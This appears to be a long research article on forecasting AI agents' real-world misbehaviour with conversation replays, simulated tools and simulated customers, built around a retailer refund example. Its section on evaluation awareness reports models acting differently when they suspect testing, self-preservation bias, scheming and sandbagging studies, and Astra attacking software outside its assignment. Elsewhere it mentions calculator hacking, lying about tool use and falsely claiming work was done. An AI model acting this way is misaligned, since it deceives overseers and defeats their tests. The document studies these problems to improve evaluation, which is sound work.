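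Williams and colleagues explain how the replay compared with an assumption of no change partly by noting that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects. The replay was closer to the real rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Part of this difference comes from the grouping itself, because an assumption of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every failure in the first group.

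Their other explanation is a constant bias in the replay, as the harassment results illustrate. The simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The replay correctly predicted little change, but its rates for both models were far too low. A firm could correct for this bias by also replaying the old model and applying only the simulated change to the old model's known rate. For harassment, that gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across all nine kinds of disallowed content in the published comparison, the correction lowers the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5× to 1.25×. This calculation uses outcomes that are already known, so the correction still needs a trial on a future release.

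### Two sources of error

A replay can mispredict a new model's behavior because the test environment differs from the real one, for instance if a search tool returns different results than it would in real use. It can also mispredict because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the earlier one. Once the new model is in use, its developer can separate the two errors by running the replay again, this time on the model's own conversations with users.

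Call the original forecast F, the rate from this second replay S and the real rate R. F and S come from the same model in the same test environment, and only the conversations differ, so any gap between them comes from the changed mix of conversations. S and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any gap between them comes from the environment. The two ratios multiply to give the full error:

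F/R = (F/S) × (S/R).

Suppose the retailer forecast 4 wrongful refunds per 1,000 replies, the second replay gives 6, and the real rate is 12. The real rate is then 3 times the forecast. The changed conversations account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2. If the forecast had been 9, the changed conversations would have made it too high, and the two errors would have partly cancelled. The real rate would have been only about 1.3 times the forecast, and the retailer might have trusted an environment that halved the measured failure rate.

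For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, and they say they have since fixed it. OpenAI considers it good news that the environment caused these errors, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

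That interpretation is reasonable for chat but less reassuring for agents, because they depend more heavily on the systems around them, and an inaccurate copy of an order database has no single fix. Also, the error from changed conversations was small for releases a few months apart, in a product that people kept using in much the same way.

For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's period of use than between neighbouring models, though changes to system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones might have been a better choice. A retailer with a rush of returns every January would have to weigh recent data against data from previous Januaries.

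### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is another possible source of error. The retailer's sandbox might contain a customer named Test User with an order numbered 12345. An agent that realizes from this that it is being tested could be more or less careful than it would be with a real customer.

To measure how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use, Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of the model complete transcripts and asked them to classify each as one or the other. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests. They also labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests came largely from people trying out its abilities or asking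 for help with schoolwork.

These percentages describe what a model can work out when asked, not how often it considers during a task that it might be being tested. Researchers who read GPT-5.2's reasoning found that it mentioned its alignment being tested in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's wishes. The rate was 1.2% on tests of whether the model would cheat to get a high score. It was zero on four tests of ability, although the copies had recognised nearly all of those transcripts as tests when asked. The rate was 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones.

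A model that writes "this is probably a test" may still do what it would have done otherwise. To show that recognising a test affects behaviour, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its situation, keep the task the same, and see whether it acts differently. Many published figures don't show this because they rely on another model's reading of the first model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such judgements do not establish causation.

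### Acting differently because of it

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) comes closest to the needed experiment. In the runs it studied, the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was probing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned the first way. To check whether the reasoning caused the difference, Zhuang and Aranguri took runs in which the model had not mentioned a test and inserted a sentence of one kind or the other at the start of its reasoning. Ten of 11 such sentences shifted compliance in the expected direction.

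For that model, then, a belief about the purpose of a test changes behaviour and can make the model more or less compliant. A developer who knows only how often a model recognises tests therefore can't tell in which direction the results are skewed. The experiment used one model of moderate size, and an inserted sentence may influence a model differently from its own reasoning.

Other researchers change a model's belief that it is being tested by steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026), researchers trained a model to write Python code in one style during tests and another in real use. Steering made it use the second style during tests too. This shows that a model can behave differently when tested and that steering can sometimes remove the difference.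 Because the researchers trained the model to behave this way, the result does not show how often ordinary models do so.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It measured how often models favoured their own survival, then used steering to suppress any awareness of being tested. If the models had been hiding the tendency from testers, suppressing that awareness should have raised the rate, but it did not in either of the two models the researchers could steer. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when they steered away from awareness and to 27.0% when they steered towards it. Since both directions lowered the rate, the steering itself probably had side effects, which weakens the result as evidence of honesty.

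*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that techniques for detecting test recognition in a model's internal activity can pick up the format of the prompt instead. An experimenter who suppresses that signal may then have suppressed something other than the model's belief that it is being tested.

For the models that companies deploy, the evidence is mostly indirect. In 2025 OpenAI trained its o3 model against scheming, and covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the result. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that some training of this kind at least doubled models' awareness of being tested. He also described a larger training run in which this awareness rose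 from 2% to 20.6%. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it had already influenced alignment test results for current models, citing work on its own o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, contains the latest large replay. OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Replays did not match real work as closely in this harder setting as they did in the ChatGPT study, though the comparison is rough because the original work came from several models.

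When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. But this filter can't remove tasks on which a model recognized a test without saying so, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's.

Outside testers were more cautious about their own results on Astra. Apollo Research found that the model mentioned a test in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this much awareness and only a few days for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model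 because the model mentioned tests so often.

The UK AI Security Institute faced the opposite problem. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment, and its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies the environment as fake, the test overstates the danger. The institute does not yet know whether this suspicion affected Astra's behavior. It notes that in past incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

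The retailer can avoid much of this problem by using real refund conversations, which give the model few clues that it is being tested. The retailer would still be wise to count how often the model mentions a test in the replay and in live use. A large gap between the two rates would be a reason to distrust the forecast, even without proof that the model behaved differently.

### A replay with public conversations

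Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

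The difference between 1.75 and 2.44 gives a rough idea of how much the error grows when the replayed conversations don't match the use being predicted. The WildChat conversations are two to three years older than that use and come from a different group of people, but the average error was less than one and a half times as large.

The forecasts are much less accurate for some kinds of failure than for others. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds they considered closest to agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work was done, than for the rest. About two-thirds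 of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, so such failures have few chances to occur.

Calculator hacking is on that list of six, yet replaying WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1 produced it at close to its real rate. Old conversations can evidently reveal a failure that did not exist when people wrote them, if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

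WildChat failure rates were moderately useful for ranking models. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat rate and by their real rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. They also ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios, this ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by Petri score. Both of those rankings come from tests rather than real use, and Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether the agreement reflects serious risks or only ordinary faults that both methods detect.

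Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Graders normally use that reasoning to judge some kinds of misbehaviour. For these, Williams and colleagues found that withholding it raised the average WildChat error from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who used more models, found a rise from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error grew most for forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty, which makes sense because hidden doubt is hard to spot in the reply alone.

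### What the chat results cover

The main study concerns single replies in consumer chat. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI learn from their data, and only with the versions of its models that reason before answering. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and all traffic from the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. A refund agent would probably use the API and would have to open customers' photographs, so the results leave out the traffic most like the retailer's.

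The outcomes also concern only the first of the retailer's three predictions, how the model behaves. None of the 20 categories records whether the user got the right answer or whether a business gained from it.

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had rebuilt its safeguards for models that work for long periods. It wrote that a useful test should match real use in both the mix of tasks and their length. Replaying a single chat reply can match the mix, but not the length of a job in which an agent makes hundreds of tool calls, each depending on what the earlier ones changed. A sample of conversations will also miss failures that are rare enough.

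The method needs past conversations with an AI agent, which a firm automating a task for the first time doesn't have. The retailer could replay old emails between customers and staff, but people may write differently to a machine, and they will certainly try new tricks on it. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains markedly new abilities or tools. If the retailer's old agent could only answer questions and the new one can issue refunds, last year's conversations won't include replies from customers whose refunds the agent sent to the wrong account.

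## Rebuilding the tools and systems an agent acts on

A tester can replay a chat using only the text that came before the reply. To test an agent that issues refunds, the tester also needs an order system for the agent to act on, and each of the agent's actions can change what that system returns next.

Suppose last month's recordings include a customer who paid $100 for the boots with the split sole. The old agent looked up the order, found $100 available to refund and asked for a photograph. It then looked up the order again, found the same $100 and refunded it all. After the first lookup, the new agent instead pays $30 as compensation, which the policy allows without a photograph, and then looks up the order again. This second lookup should return $70, but the recording still contains $100 because the old agent hadn't refunded anything before its second lookup.

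If the new agent trusts the recorded answer and refunds another $100, the customer receives $130 for boots that cost $100. The agent might instead take the unchanged balance as a sign that its first payment had failed, and send the $30 again. The real database would have shown $70, and the agent might then have paid the right amount. In both cases the recording caused the error, but the grader would count it as the agent's mistake.

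Other people change the record too. In the original run, the warehouse may have scanned the returned boots while the old agent was waiting for the photograph. A faster agent would look up the order before the scan. The tester has to decide whether to replay the scan at the same time of day or at the same point in the conversation, and the recording doesn't show which is right.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

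The retailer can answer the agent's tool calls from recordings, a resettable copy of its systems, a language model that imitates the tools, or the live systems in read-only mode. Recordings take little effort to use and contain real answers, including error messages, but they no longer apply once the agent acts differently from the recorded run.

A resettable copy of a system runs the system's real code on copied data. If an agent makes a $30 payment from a $100 balance, the balance in the copy falls to $70, and the tester restores the original data before the next case. According to *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), building a reliable copy usually takes substantial manual work. A retailer also doesn't own its payment company's software, so it would have to write an imitation of that part.

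*MCP-Persona* (2026) built imitations of real tools and compared them with the originals. Each comparison began by recreating the data as it stood before the real call, so that an imitation wouldn't fail merely because it lacked a particular user. On two measures of text similarity, the imitations' replies scored about three times as high as a baseline's. The baseline gave generic error messages where the real server gave specific ones. Similar wording is useful to an agent that has to react to an error, but it doesn't prove that the data changed correctly.

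Faults in a copy can also go unnoticed. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a business sandbox that returned wrong results in four ways without any error message. Queries in syntax the sandbox didn't recognise returned no matches. A misspelled field name cancelled a filter, so the agent received the whole database as if it were the result of a narrower search. Every portfolio had the same plausible figures. And when an agent widened a search, it received only the 50 records that best complied with its instructions, which hid the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure. They found this last fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be hiding misbehaviour, and they threw out 51 runs in all.

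A language model can simulate a tool's reply to any call without a copied database, but it is poor at tracking what has changed. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the full data before a tool call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply and every resulting change to the data. The models left the data alone at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but got the resulting data exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases when a call changed something.

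Their replies were often more accurate than their data. On calls that changed something, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right reply 75.7% of the time and the right data 22.7% of the time. In the refund case, it might correctly confirm the $30 payment but leave the balance at $100, and nobody reading the transcript would notice until a later lookup. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% when one item changed and was 4% or less when five did. A single refund could change five items: the order's status, its balance, the payment ledger, the customer's history and the time of the last update.

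Exact matching is a harsh standard because a wrong timestamp counts as much as a wrong amount, and no model can guess a time that the real tool reads from a clock. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues supplied the correct data before every call, so errors did not carry over from one call to the next as they would in a full simulation.

Some of these errors may not matter to the task. *Gecko* (2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts on runs with real and simulated tools. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it recognised 87.5% of the failures with either. This suggests that simulated answers can be good enough for judging whether a task succeeded, at least on that benchmark.

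Read-only access to the live systems gives the agent correct facts about products and stock, but those systems can't reflect what it has done during the test. They also show records as they are today. For last month's boots, the live order record already contains the full refund that the old agent paid, so the new agent would see the outcome of the case it is supposed to decide. Letting the agent write to the live systems would make them reflect its actions, but as Williams and colleagues point out, the test could then cause the harm it is meant to forecast. Several tests in 2026 reached real systems although the people running them believed the tests were isolated.

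### OpenAI's coding experiment

OpenAI combined all four methods in an experiment on its staff's coding work. Williams and colleagues sampled about 120,000 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 as a coding agent from those for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. They had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each run, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

The tool simulator had four resources. It had the original run, so it could return the recorded answer to an identical call and adapt that answer for a similar one. It also had a container with the codebase from the time of the run, where it could execute many commands and return the true result. It could search a store of past calls and answers for examples of what particular tools usually return, and it could consult read-only versions of network services.

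To measure realism, the researchers gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a run followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the endings apart. Each aid appeared to help on its own. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a simulator with the codebase and the original run reached 47.5%, so those two aids may provide most of the realism.

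A simulator can produce runs that a judge can't reliably tell from real ones and still forecast failure rates poorly. Suppose that 2% of real runs include a service outage, that outages cause half of the agent's misbehaviour, and that the simulator never produces one. A judge that spots every outage and otherwise guesses would be right 51% of the time, so the simulation would look almost perfect while missing half the misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so the danger is realistic. Their simulator can copy outages from the original run, but only where the new run stays close to it.

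The judge also reads text, and the errors that Liu and colleagues found often did not show up in the text. When a call should have changed at least three items and the model got the data wrong, four of the seven models they tested still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. OpenAI tuned the instructions for its simulator and judge against each other over eight rounds. This makes the judge harder to fool, but it does not show how a stronger model would have done.

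OpenAI also checked the rates more directly, and found that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, the rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within error bars of the real ones. This is better evidence than the judge's verdicts, but it comes from a fairly easy case. A model repeating its own work is likely to make many of the same tool calls, so the recorded answers fit, whereas a new model will more often make calls that differ from the recorded ones.

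The replay forecast somewhat more misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in most categories, nearly all of it minor. Some of the increases came from GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, or acting when the user had only asked a question. Both models had a rate of 0.01% at the second-highest level of severity, and neither reached the highest. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain only about 12 serious cases, so one model could have a 50% higher rate of them than the other without the test detecting the difference.

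Williams and colleagues did not compare the GPT-5.5 coding forecast with what GPT-5.5 later did in staff's work, the comparison a retailer would most want to see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that changes to the simulation had made a fair check infeasible even for GPT-5.5's chat forecasts. A firm that wants to check its forecasts against real results therefore has to keep the old simulator and graders running until those results arrive.

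### What office benchmarks leave out

Few firms have thousands of recorded agent runs, so many will look at public benchmarks instead. Lu and colleagues, who surveyed the 27 AI companies, built AlphaEval with 94 tasks from seven firms that use agents in their main business. The tasks keep the loosely worded requests and scattered documents of the original work, and the agents do them in isolated containers. The best of 14 combinations of model and agent product scored 64.41 out of 100. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53.45 in another product, so a retailer should test the whole product it intends to buy.

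Lu and colleagues compare AlphaEval with more than 90 other benchmarks on seven features, including whether the tasks come from paying customers and whether experts checked the criteria. None of the seven covers how the workplace behaves while the agent is working. In a plain container, the agent won't be denied permission to make a large payment, encounter a service outage or find an outdated record unless the designer arranges it. It also has no colleagues who might misread an instruction or edit the same file.

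Some tests add one or two of these. AutomationBench, which Ahmed and Khalil (2026) mention in *Memphis*, fills several simulated business applications with irrelevant and sometimes misleading records. OpenAI tests whether a model can finish a task without overwriting changes that a user has made in the same workspace. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, scored 0.83 for leaving the user's changes intact, but only 0.44 for doing that and completing the task correctly. A benchmark in which only the agent changes the workspace would not detect that an agent overwrites other people's work.

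*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) defends sandboxes against the complaint that they leave out too much. It argues that a tester comparing two models has to give both the same conditions, which is difficult in live systems. This defense holds as long as the missing conditions would affect both models about equally. A sandbox without outages can give the same score to a refund agent that retries after an outage and one that tells the customer the money has been sent.

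### The same agent in a simulation and in reality

Very few studies have tested the same agent on both a real task and a simulation of it. Ahmed and Khalil had the model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo by chat. Sol had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it produced two. The researchers then simulated the first two shifts, with a language model playing the workers, the shops and the city. Over five simulated runs, Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per run.

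The real and simulated results differ more than they appear to. After two shifts of the real project, Sol had no finished lamp, even though it had been using more reasoning effort than in the simulation. With only one real run, nobody can tell whether the simulation was too easy or Sol was unlucky in Cairo. Sol repeated its real mistakes in the simulation, buying too few lamp stands and giving up the search for more, but this is weak evidence that the simulation can predict anything new, because Ahmed and Khalil built it from the record of those mistakes. A better test would be to have Claude Opus 5.5, which delivered 2.2 lamps in the simulation, manage the same workers in Cairo.

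Colleagues also made records stale in the real project. Each spending request set money aside until a worker reported the purchase or cancelled the request, and the workers often forgot. On the last afternoon, 17 of 33 requests were still open, and Sol saw only about 100 pounds available, although the workers reported spending just 3,045 pounds over the whole project.

On its own, the simulating model did not produce this kind of trouble. In one early run, the simulated workers couldn't find the delivery address, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, they found it easily. An untested lamp design worked every time, and the workers' only mistakes were late reports and short detours. Ahmed and Khalil then set the important facts before each run and matched the rate of setbacks to that of the real project. A separate program now randomizes when workers make mistakes and what kind they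 make.

They also adapt a mathematical result on how a simulator's errors add up. Let J be the agent's average score in reality, Ĵ its average score in the simulation, and R the highest possible score. Let εₜ be the simulator's error at step t, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that reality and the simulator give to any outcome of that step. Then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ R × (average ε₁ + average ε₂ + … + average ε_H),

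where H is the number of steps and the averages cover the situations this agent reaches in reality. To see why, imagine the real and simulated runs side by side, sharing the same outcome whenever possible. At step t they part with probability εₜ, so the chance that they part at all is no more than the sum. Once they have parted, their scores can differ by at most R.

If a refund agent makes 20 tool calls and the simulator's error is 1% per call, the real and simulated success rates differ by at most 20 percentage points. With 100 calls the limit is 100 points, so any difference is possible. The true difference may be far smaller, since many errors don't affect the result. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the errors in their own simulator. The formula is still useful because it counts only errors in situations that the agent reaches. A sandbox that the retailer has checked with its old agent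 may therefore be accurate for that agent but inaccurate for a new one that reaches different situations.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made many more paired comparisons by running the same scenarios in a simulator and in a real smart home. All 240 trials with lights passed in the simulator, but a camera in the home caught 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. In five trials of a pilot with a single light, the light was still on a tenth of a second after the "off" command, though it was always off once the system had settled. A refund has a similar delay between the payment company's confirmation and the money reaching the customer, so the retailer has to decide which of the two its test should check.

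The home's records were also unreliable. After someone switched on a television by other means, the system kept reporting the television's old state, in some trials for more than two and a half minutes. Opening and closing a door 20 times produced 85 recorded changes. Similarly, a refund agent that received several notices for one returned parcel could pay the refund several times, and a sandbox that sent only one notice per return would never test for this error.

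Most of these trials followed fixed plans. When Zhan and colleagues let agents choose their own steps in the simulator, two of the agents kept to the planned scenario in only 52% to 88% of runs, so the other runs had no matching case for comparison. A second simulator did not help find errors, because it agreed with the first on every case that both covered. Live measurements were more useful for predicting failures. The researchers used earlier trials to estimate, for each kind of check, how often a pass in the simulator was followed by a failure in the home. They then predicted failures for a lamp triggered by a door sensor, a set-up they had not yet measured physically. In all 11 test sessions, these predictions beat a baseline that ignored the kind of check.

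## Simulated users compared with real people

A tester with a perfect copy of the order system still needs a customer. The usual substitute is a simulated user, which works from a written brief. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents, the brief states what the customer wants, a few facts and some conditions. In one brief, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but will exchange only the thermostat if the right keyboard is out of stock. The agent doesn't see the brief. It has a policy to follow and tools for searching and changing the store's database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state and whether the agent supplied the required information.

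The brief specifies what the customer wants but not how she asks for it. A model playing the customer with the split boots might open with her name, order number and delivery date, leaving the agent only to look up the order and issue the refund. A real customer may write "boots broke, want my money back", and the agent then has to find out who she is and which of her two recent pairs she means. If the agent opens the wrong order, the simulated customer may supply the right number, while a real one may just repeat that it's wrong or accept a refund for the other pair without noticing. An agent that is bad at asking questions could therefore pass the simulated test and still fail with real customers.

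### The same tasks with people and with models

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University compared simulated users with real people. They recruited 451 people online to play the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks about airline bookings or retail orders. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations with the agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

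The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most favourable ones. A retailer that had tested with only one of those would have expected about 22 failures per 100 conversations, but would have had about 36 with real customers.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a person returning an air purifier was asked for his name and postcode. He replied with two words and a number, got an authentication error, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and used a polite phrase in 15.3%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o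 apologised and suggested that the agent add bags to a different booking in the meantime.

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate people, and the agent succeeded less often with these than with real participants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' failure to follow the brief. Some of them opened the conversation by introducing themselves as the customer-service agent. A simulator can therefore make an agent look worse by playing the customer badly. Greater realism could also lower success rates. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the maker's own tests of one such family of models, UserLM, as showing that realistic users expose weaknesses in assistants.

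### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, the researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6.

The four D scores cover style, how much information the user gives and when, requests for clarification, and the kinds of reactions that errors provoke. Each averages the scores of several simple counts. A count of M for the simulator and H for people scores 200 × min(M, H)/(M + H). For the polite phrases, that gives 200 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

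Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with real people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the size of the gap at each level, and average the gaps, weighting each level by its number of tasks. A simulator that overstates success by 10 points on half the tasks and understates it by 10 points on the other half has an ECE of 0.10, although its overall success rate is exactly right.

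The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the groups of participants with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

A simulator with a high index score doesn't necessarily forecast well, because five of the index's six parts concern manner and opinions. The average ECE between groups of people was 0.081. Three simulators came close to that, with 0.081 to 0.087, yet their index scores were only 60.3, 61.9 and 68.4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an ECE of 0.119. For a retailer that wants to know its success rate, the ECE is more useful than a measure of how polite the simulated customers are.

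### What customers thought of the result

After each of the 495 conversations, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Automatic scoring marked 315 of the runs as passes and 180 as failures, but participants were no more likely to call a run successful if it had passed. They judged 70.6% of the failures successful, and 33% of the passes failed or only partly successful. Overall, their judgments differed from the automatic score in roughly 230 conversations, or nearly half.

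The program wasn't necessarily wrong each time. A customer reads what the agent writes but can't see the database, so she may be happy with a refund that the agent announced but never paid, or with one that the policy forbids. The program can also be wrong, because it accepts only one final state and fails an agent that solves the problem another way. Earlier audits also found faults in some of tau-bench's tasks and scoring rules. Correct refusals further complicate the comparison. The program passed 81% of the runs in which participants reported that policy had blocked the request and that the agent had explained this, but a customer in that position still doesn't get what she asked for.

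The retailer can't substitute the simulated customer's ratings for those of real people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher than the participants did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than the participants in judging whether the task was done.

### Harder tasks and other speakers

A second study of tau-bench, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found a less uniform pattern. It used an older agent, GPT-4o, and only the retail tasks. The first experiment changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A retailer that upgraded its simulated customer between two tests could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

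To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each took the customer's role in four tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, compared with 50.0% in the simulation. On the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

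The result for the hardest tasks is probably partly luck. An agent that can solve a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about one time in six, so some of these tasks would look easier on any second try. This can't explain the drop from 60% to 39% on the moderate tasks. But each difficulty level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could change its result considerably.

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that agents did better with them overall, but they differ on other habits. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found simulators wordier than people. Seshadri and colleagues found that messages were about the same length, but that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of theirs, compared with 9.8% for people. The choice of simulators and agents may explain the difference, since a customer's questions depend partly on what the agent has just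 written. The agents' success rates with people, 63.6% and 45.2%, aren't comparable because the studies used different agents and tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of speakers. The Carnegie Mellon sample was poorly suited to this because it was mostly white Americans whose main language was English. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Among younger participants, the simulation matched Indian speakers as poorly as it matched AAVE speakers. Because the simulated customer gives one success rate for everyone, a retailer relying on it would not learn that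 some of its customers get much worse service.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with real people. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with real people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work for months on the agent's tool calls when the larger problem was misunderstandings between the agent and customers.

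Some of those human errors may come from the role-play, though. A participant can misread the brief and ask for the wrong keyboard, whereas a real customer usually knows which keyboard she wants. Role-play could also make people easier to deal with, because their own money isn't at stake. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used another model to remove conversations in which a participant had played the part badly, which may have excluded some that resembled a real shop's conversations with confused customers. We can't tell from the studies which of these effects is larger.

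### Making the simulated customer more human

Telling the model to be less polite has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty, which had been close to the human rate, doubled, and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to limit its politeness, the match improved for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

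As with simulated tools, simulated users that seem real may still be poor predictors of how an agent will perform in real use. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, four annotators saw pairs of conversations and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations to compare several ways of building simulators. The methods whose users seemed most human were often not the ones that best reproduced the agent's successes and failures.

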